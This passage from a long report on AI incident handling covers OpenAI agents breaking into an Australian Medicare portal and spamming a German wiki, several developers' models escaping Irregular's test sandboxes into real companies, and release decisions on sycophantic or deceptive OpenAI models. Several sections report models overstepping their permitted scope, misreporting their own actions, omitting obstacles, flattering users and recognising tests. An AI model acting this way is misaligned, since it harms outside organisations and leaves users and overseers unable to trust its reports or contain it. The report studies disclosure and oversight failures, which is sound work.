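The second delay was partly due to how OpenAI presented the news. Information Age describes the message as an email about a "security vulnerability". Security teams regularly receive such reports and usually start by checking whether the flaw is real, as Services Australia did. If OpenAI had labelled the email as a report of an intrusion by an AI agent, it might have reached senior officials sooner, because the first question would have been what the agent took.

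The agency has itself been slow to report breaches. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it had reported 117 of 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. OpenAI's 29 days were shorter, but the comparison is too favorable to OpenAI. The agency was telling a regulator about breaches it already knew of and could contain, whereas OpenAI was, as far as anyone has shown, the only party that knew of a vulnerability in someone else's server.

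The Australian public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready to. The government needed some of this time to confirm the flaw and work on repairs, and publicity before a repair could have helped attackers. These are reasons to delay a public announcement, but not a private warning to the server's owner.

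### The wiki

OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to the previously dormant German wiki. The posts resemble the notes that agents had left for one another on OpenAI's internal package server, but the wiki belonged to someone else.

OpenAI confirmed the incident in a post on X. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders learnt of it weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that does not answer the report that leaders kept the incident hidden.

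OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared. It had used a conventional security incident plan for the Hugging Face incident because another company had suffered a break-in. Posting on a wiki usually doesn't require a break-in, and the episode looked to OpenAI like a research finding. This reasoning is partly sound, because another example adds little if researchers already know that agents leave messages for one another.

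A moderator of the wiki would need to know that these particular posts came from OpenAI, whether more were on the way and whom to ask to stop them. General research about agents that exchange notes would not provide that information. A moderator can delete posts and block accounts, but only OpenAI could halt the agents at their source or explain what the messages were for. Whether a finding is new is therefore a poor test for deciding whether to tell a website's owner what is happening on the site, even though it is a good test for deciding whether to publish research.

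### How the category decides who hears

OpenAI's handling of four events in 2026 shows how much depended on the label its staff gave them.

| Event | How OpenAI first treated it | Whom it told | Time after OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the package server, July | Fault in a supplier's product | JFrog, the supplier | One day |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Security incident at another company | Hugging Face | Same day |
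| Medicare portal, found in August | Technical matter, reported as a vulnerability | Public tip-off inbox at Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| German wiki | Misalignment of a kind already shared | The public, on X | Weeks |

An incident's category first determines which staff handle it. The customary report from one security team to another worked well with JFrog. At Services Australia, it reached people who could repair the server, but no one responsible for the government's dealings with the AI company whose agent had broken in. When researchers treat an incident as an example of model behaviour, they usually publish their findings, and they can reasonably wait until they understand the behaviour better.

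An event's category also determines whether a reporting deadline applies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed in full, gives a developer five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If staff classify an event as misalignment and nobody can identify a breach or measurable harm, neither deadline applies.

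The Medicare intrusion involved a vulnerability, a security breach and a misaligned agent. The server's owner needs to know about the vulnerability, officials need to know about the breach, and OpenAI's training staff need to know why a model given a question about skin medicines broke into a server. If the company chooses one of these labels early, the other two groups may not be told. It would be safer to check separately, for each event, whether anyone outside the company owns a system that the agents touched.

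### Whether a standard existed

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was "past time" to define one. Kwon similarly told the Australian committee that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary actions and should probably have consulted more people about it.

The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed a standard, the EU code, but accepted that the code doesn't cover misalignment that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. OpenAI's argument therefore largely holds for the wiki incident. The EU rules would also have done little for the people affected in either case, because developers report to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and those reports don't by themselves reach a wiki moderator or an agency in Canberra.

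The lack of a reporting standard is a much weaker explanation in the Medicare case. OpenAI had no settled rule for reporting misalignment in July either, yet it promptly notified JFrog and Hugging Face. Staff did so by following the ordinary practice of telling the owner of a vulnerable or compromised system, which also covered a government server on which an OpenAI model had run commands. The missing standard could explain uncertainty about which ministers to call or how to describe the agent's behaviour, but not why OpenAI didn't tell the server's owner for 29 days.

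OpenAI had no clear legal obligation to report the incident in Australia. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that reporting was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that Anthropic would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had not yet had to do so, because its search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Orr's answer suggests that a developer can commit to a short deadline before the field agrees on one.

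### OpenAI's new targets

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and set itself disclosure targets of six and twelve business days. The effect of such targets depends on which event starts the count. The security team had the Medicare intrusion on record on 12 August. If the targets had applied from that date, they would have expired on 20 and 28 August, and OpenAI would have missed both. OpenAI was waiting for its investigation to finish before sending its email, so if the count had started only when the investigation was complete, it could have met the same targets and still sent the email on 10 September.

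A target that starts when OpenAI becomes aware of an intrusion would not shorten the 55 days it took to find this one. Faster detection depends on monitoring, which OpenAI has expanded since July. Kwon told the committee that, shortly before the hearing, real-time alarms during training had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

Two days is well within six business days, whichever event starts the count. But this is a single case, reported by the company itself two weeks into a public scandal in the same country, when its staff had strong reasons to hurry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Reporting quickly on that backlog will be harder, because old cases take longer to reconstruct and staff are tempted to wait for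 the full story, as they did with Medicare.

### What Australia has established since October

The government ran a "rapid review" alongside the parliamentary inquiry. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but published neither the report nor its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese and three ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but did not release their evidence for that judgement. The documents tabled on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, added the date of 12 August and the hour-by-hour account of how Services Australia handled the email. Kwon's testimony remains the fullest public explanation of why OpenAI waited.

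Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text only recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, including of misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties. If the law covers misaligned behaviour in itself, it could apply to an episode like the wiki incident, which does not clearly fit any category in the EU code.

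The review also recommends exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could discourage the reports that the government wants, since a company that discloses an intrusion may be supplying evidence against itself. The review tries to address this by separately recommending legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties over the Medicare incident. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

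Kwon's testimony exposed a difficulty in enforcing a reporting law. If Services Australia might never have found the intrusion without OpenAI's email, a regulator might not have found it either, and could hardly have penalised the company for failing to report it. The government is considering requiring developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, but to detect an unreported intrusion, an outsider would need access to the records of what agents did during training and tests, where OpenAI found this one.

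## Cyber tests run with an outside contractor in 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to stay inside a simulation. All four developers had hired the same contractor, Irregular, which builds test environments and runs models in them. The company started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. OpenAI and Google learned of their models' break-ins only when Irregular told them.

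The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their models without the usual cyber safeguards. A developer gets more varied scenarios from a contractor than it could build alone, and an independent view of its model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

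### When each developer found out

| Developer | Date of the test | How the developer found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | The earliest in April, another in June | Its own review of transcripts, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | A further search of transcripts, August | September |
| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
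| Meta | No date given | No date given; Irregular says it told all relevant developers in late July | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity test runs two days after OpenAI first disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs searched had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. It could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

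The search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, about seven months after the test, Anthropic found the January incident while gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as serious.

Meta's account is the least detailed. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. In its reply, reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was still investigating. Meta didn't say when the test took place or when it learned of the break-in.

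Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Anthropic's incidents in January and April came earlier, although TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggests that Gemini could be the first model to escape a test.

### What each side knew about the network

Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. OpenAI (2026) describes the same instruction in its tests with Irregular. In both cases, the models could reach the internet. Google's test environment was also meant to be isolated, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Neither Google nor Meta appears to have said what its model was told about internet access.

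Anthropic's July post first attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, and later to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about until Anthropic's review. These explanations point to different failures. If Irregular's engineers meant to seal the network and got a setting wrong, nobody had the correct information, and better communication would have helped only if it had prompted someone to test the connection. If the engineers opened the network to make the exercise realistic while Anthropic believed it was closed, the failure would be non-transmission, because the engineers knew about the connection but that information never reached Anthropic.

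Irregular says in its post that it made internet access available unintentionally. It adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access and that settings vary between experiments, and it promises a clearer process for agreeing each challenge's set-up with customers. Someone may have allowed access for one purpose without realising that it extended to these machines. Anthropic's statement that neither side knew makes a technical mistake somewhat more likely, but only the set-up documents and messages between the two companies could confirm it. Neither company alleges that the other withheld anything.

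The companies also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions in one scenario gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and that a few models went after a real website "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic says none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be right, because giving a model an address to start from doesn't forbid it to go elsewhere. Anthropic calls the prompt its own, but Irregular controlled the network that the prompt described, so a false sentence about the internet could stay in the prompt unless one company checked the other's work.

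The real website had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular says it usually checks for such clashes but missed this one because of human oversight and because the site was little known. It also warns that someone may register a matching domain after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these explanations imply different failures and that Irregular doesn't identify which one applied. A better search would have found the site if it already existed, but only a repeated check would have found it if it appeared later.

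Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how many tests were involved. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Anthropic's version is more credible because it describes the three scenarios separately, and only one of them involved the shared name. Irregular may be using "scenario" to mean a whole family of tests. The difference matters to Irregular's other clients, who would need to know whether to search the records of one exercise or of everything Irregular had run for them.

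### How a contract boundary loses information

When a developer tests a model on its own machines, the prompt writers can ask the network staff whether the network is sealed. When a contractor is involved, they may have to ask another company. The contractor may assume that the client has read the set-up, and the client may assume that a specialist has tested it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In these tests, another company had built that layer. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and its security work had missed third-party tests "above all".

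Records can also be divided between companies. Anthropic found the break-ins from transcripts of what its models did, but network logs would have shown outgoing connections more directly. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected those logs, who was responsible for reading them, and whether staff at either company had noticed odd traffic before 23 July. He complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed these points. OpenAI more clearly depended on its contractor, as it cites Irregular's investigation for the extent of the damage. That investigation was still under way and had found no effect beyond the affected site's own data.

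Irregular argues that the break-ins were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of hostile activity. This is a good explanation of why a reviewer might not notice that an attack had hit the wrong target, but it explains much less well why nobody noticed the internet connection. In a test that should have no internet access, a single outgoing connection is enough to show a fault, provided the reviewer knows how the test was meant to be set up.

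A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is roughly comparable. The institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models acted outside the permitted targets. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute knew the network was open and the misbehaviour still occurred, but monitoring cut the time to detection from months to days. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity.

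The third difficulty is confidentiality, though the evidence for it is indirect because the contracts are not public. A contractor that tests unreleased models for competing companies will normally owe each of them secrecy. Irregular waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had made statements, out of respect for their processes. It had earlier declined to tell The Record whether there were incidents beyond those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

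At least one more customer, Google, was affected. Irregular published its account on 14 August, after it had told Google about the Gemini break-ins but five weeks before Google acknowledged them. Either Irregular didn't count Google as a relevant customer, or its statement was wrong. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, so an outsider could have suspected that the account was incomplete.

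Secrecy between clients can also affect the victims. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the website with the shared name. A developer that wrote to the site's owner could describe only what its own model had done. Only Irregular was in a position to tell the owner about all of the intrusions. It says it made sure affected parties were notified, but doesn't describe what they were told.

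### Whether one discovery could have warned the others

The warning spread quickly once Anthropic had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers in the same environment, though OpenAI doesn't say when, or whether Irregular named the developers. Irregular was able to warn OpenAI privately despite any secrecy it owed its clients. A contractor can report a fault in its own network without revealing whose model exposed it.

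OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had started this chain, and eight days after publishing it, the company received a warning about its own models as a result. This is fairly strong evidence that one developer's account can help others. OpenAI only had to describe a type of failure that Anthropic could search for in its own records, and did not need to know about Irregular's network.

The warning came too late to prevent any of the break-ins whose dates are known. Protecting Google in May would have required somebody to notice Anthropic's January or April incident when it happened. If Anthropic had read the January transcript that month and told Irregular, a check of the network might have closed the connection before the later tests. This assumes that the same fault caused all the incidents. Irregular called the disclosed cases one underlying issue, but it did so before Anthropic had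 announced the January incident. No published account shows that anyone at any of the companies knew of a break-in before 23 July. On this evidence, the main failure between January and July was that nobody detected the break-ins, so the companies would have had nothing to report under an agreement to share incidents.

The published dates show only one delay in the sharing itself, over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Anthropic stopped all its own cyber tests on 23 July but did not tell Irregular until four days later. Other clients' models could have run in the same environment in the meantime. Neither company says whether any did.

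### Google's decision not to publish

Google knew about the incidents from late July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Citing the Journal's report, Willison (2026) notes in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* that Google thought the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped when it found that it was inside a real company. But Google says it made sure the three companies knew and informed federal authorities. It has not given dates for those notices or named the version of Gemini.

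Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company with a bug bounty has agreed to be tested, and these three had not. The claim of no harm is harder to judge from outside. In July, Anthropic argued that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by its models. After a longer investigation, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and it called the models' conduct reckless. Google's assurance that its model "acted appropriately" may prove more accurate, but it is based on the company's own reading of its records.

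The silence probably did little harm to other developers, because Irregular had already warned its clients and three developers had described the problem publicly by 5 August. But it left outsiders with a wrong count of the incidents for about six weeks, while they were judging whether Irregular's description of the problem as small and contained was believable.

### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

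Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and the organisation should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, it should also have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the challenge. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes beyond it and alert a person.

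A smaller change addresses the gap between the two companies. Prompts should now state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the internet is unavailable. If the client is mistaken about the contractor's network, such a claim may be false, but the instruction still applies.

These conditions mostly reduce each company's need to know what the other has done, which is sensible if both can be wrong. They don't require a contractor to tell Anthropic about a fault it finds while testing another developer's model, and they don't settle who keeps the network logs. OpenAI said in August that it would review how its outside testers report and escalate incidents. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

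Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google said it worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, but it did not describe the changes.

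METR's review of the Anthropic incidents has broader terms than its investigation at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, during which METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore ask whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed the open connection earlier. Anthropic doesn't mention access to Irregular's staff or network logs, without which METR could establish only Anthropic's side of the misunderstanding.

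## Test findings in three release decisions

The break-ins during outside cyber tests stayed hidden for months mainly because nobody had noticed them. Before a release, a developer has people whose job is to look for faults, and much depends on whether decision-makers receive their findings and how seriously they take them. Three release decisions involving OpenAI's models turned out very differently.

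| Decision | The finding | Whether it reached those who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Yes, but good test results outweighed it | OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later |
| GPT-4 trial in India, 2022 | None from the joint safety review, which had reportedly not taken place | OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft against the trial | Microsoft reportedly went ahead |
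| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception than in the previous model, and more actions beyond what the user had authorised | Yes | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

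OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin, compared this one to a good postmortem of a service outage. It is unusually open about a mistaken decision, although it is the company's own version and does not identify who made the decision.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. It scores the model's answers using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked useful on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal,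 which had kept sycophancy in check. Tests of the separate changes could therefore miss the fault, so OpenAI depended on its checks of the combined model to catch it.

Those checks included offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and conversation. The safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the launch process.

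Experienced model designers also spend time talking to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The testers seem to have noticed the fault, but none of them explicitly flagged it as sycophancy.

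The people deciding on the launch knew about these doubts. They considered whether to hold back the update based on "subjective flags" alone, and released it because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". A better channel between testers and managers would probably not have changed the decision, since the finding had already reached the managers.

The user trial deserved much less weight than it got. One of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up rating that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a flattering model was likely to do well. A good test result counts against a warning only if the test would probably have gone worse had the warning been right. Suppose, hypothetically, that the testers' remarks alone implied a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault, and that a model would pass the trial nine times in ten with or without the fault.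 After a pass, the chance of a fault would still be 30 per cent.

OpenAI responded fairly quickly once the model was in use. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The problem was easier to detect than in the Hugging Face case because sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations, where users could see it and complain. But users had little reason to suspect a new version. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail.

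After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly, which could reveal more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most importantly, it committed to treating deception, hallucination (the invention of false information), and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. Previously, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

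### The GPT-4 trial in India

Microsoft is a deployment operator because it runs OpenAI's models in its own products. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI for reviewing releases. The two companies established the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do.

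In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had bypassed this board in 2022. They drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they wrote that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on people in India through its Bing search engine. Microsoft reportedly went ahead without clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

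On this account, the users did not know they were trying an unreleased model, and the Deployment Safety Board had not approved it. Some people at OpenAI must have known of the plan, since the company advised against it. OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body that oversees the company, may not have known. Windows Central, summarising a report on Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive, relays a claim that he was in attendance but did not tell the directors about the test.

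OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central. The denial was general, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the account of the trial itself or only the claim about Altman. Microsoft's 2023 statement lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review. That is compatible with the New Yorker's report, because the review could have taken place after the trial and before the public release in 2023.

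If the report is right, Microsoft exposed users to the model before anyone had completed the review that might have produced a finding. Microsoft had OpenAI's advice, so a lack of warning does not explain the decision. The board seems to have had no practical way to stop a partner that already had the model. OpenAI could have given the board one by keeping the model out of Microsoft's live products until the board approved its use, if their contract allowed this.

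A trial with real users also produces findings. Semafor reported that early testers had encountered problems with Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release. Those testers may or may not have taken part in the Indian trial, but a review board that does not know about a trial cannot ask for its users' complaints and may approve a wider release without seeing them.

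### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had abandoned the launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

The testers could compare GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. At that launch, OpenAI research vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach GPT-6 Astra to stay within what the user intended (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). GPT-6.1 was worse at this. It could continue with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug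 on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

The model also described its own actions less reliably. This makes overstepping more dangerous, because a user given a false account of an agent's work may not find out that the agent overstepped. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name.

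GPT-6.1 showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The improvement and the faults may therefore have had the same cause, since a model trained to persist is also more likely to persist when it should stop and ask. OpenAI said it would investigate.

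The findings had clearly reached Jain, who publicly explained the decision. Reuters and Digital Trends do not report whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered this model, who made the final decision, or whether anyone argued for releasing it.

These findings changed the release schedule, unlike the two employees' reported warnings about monitoring. One likely reason is that the testers had measured a decline against a model already on sale, which is easier to act on than a general worry. The 2025 commitment to treat deception as a reason to block a launch may also have helped, although Jain did not mention it to Reuters. But a cancellation was also easier to defend than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and Altman had just endorsed a slower pace of development.

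InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that, despite the decision, OpenAI expected to use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training and new GPT-6 models, and that the company's pause in training its most advanced models did not affect Astra. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe too, but set "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. Staff who run a cancelled model internally need its test findings as much as customers would have, because unreleased models can also do harm, as did the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face and was never meant for release.

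Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could lower the standard when a delay became too expensive. An outside authority would not have the same commercial interest in a launch. But it would depend on OpenAI's testers for much of its evidence, so their findings would have to be passed outside the company before anyone could act on them.

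### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

When the new models report on their work, they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they encountered. This weakness resembles a fault in the cancelled model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public report on the models' safety, has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as finding the models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests apart from these omissions. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026), but it released the models in the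 meantime.

The two decisions can be consistent, because leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.1 had also gone beyond its authorised scope. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its good results are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

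Test findings can affect how a developer releases a model as well as whether it does. In an internal OpenAI test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on high-risk requests, and accepted that this made the new models less useful for permitted security work. For internal use, it built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

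Deployment operators need some of these findings too. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice to developers who build on the model. The suggested prompts tell the model to keep working under reasonable, reversible assumptions, to ask when it is blocked or the task's scope changes significantly, and to check before taking destructive steps. An operator who follows this advice relies partly on the model to mention obstacles, but it does so less reliably than its predecessor when it reports on its work. An operator who knew about these omissions could check the log of the model's actions as well as its final summary.

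### What a release decision needs from testers

A tester's remark that a model feels slightly off gives a manager little to weigh against a page of good scores. A colleague can check a more specific report, such as that the model tells angry users they are right, the same afternoon with a few dozen prompts. In April 2025, someone could have asked the uneasy testers what felt wrong and then counted how often it happened. The findings on GPT-6.1 were already specific, showing that it misreported its actions and went ahead without permission more than the model it was meant to replace.

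Testers also have to report how sure they are and what their tests could not have detected. If the GPT-4o launch file had noted that no evaluation measured sycophancy, managers would have known not to take the good scores as reassurance about it. They could also have seen that the testers' unease was almost the only direct evidence of sycophancy, which was a reason to run another test rather than dismiss the unease as subjective.

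A written duty to report test results can get a finding to the right person, but that person must also be entitled to halt the launch, and nobody should be able to launch without their agreement. Apparently, the Deployment Safety Board was entitled to halt a launch in 2022, but others could still launch without its agreement.

A developer could let any tester's warning delay a launch for a few days while colleagues run a targeted check, then require a named manager to record the reasons for going ahead. Giving every tester a veto would go too far, because testers disagree and some of their worries will be unfounded. For the GPT-4o update, a delay of a few days would have been a minor setback, since OpenAI took about five days to roll out the new version, discover the problem and restore the old one.

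## Privacy limits and the Claude faults of 2025

Once a model is in service, the best evidence of a fault is often in users' conversations. But a developer has good reason to keep those conversations from its own staff, including the engineers who have to find the fault. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models caused some users to get worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists the company's privacy controls among the reasons its engineers struggled to find the causes.

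### Three faults at once

The earliest fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4 take in up to a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). From 5 August, some short requests went to the servers set up for this, and users got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally sent many more short requests to them.

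About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. This is far higher than the initial 0.8 per cent of requests, partly because each person sends many messages. If every request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 44 requests would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong server. In practice the errors were more concentrated, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had trouble repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

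The corrupted output began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

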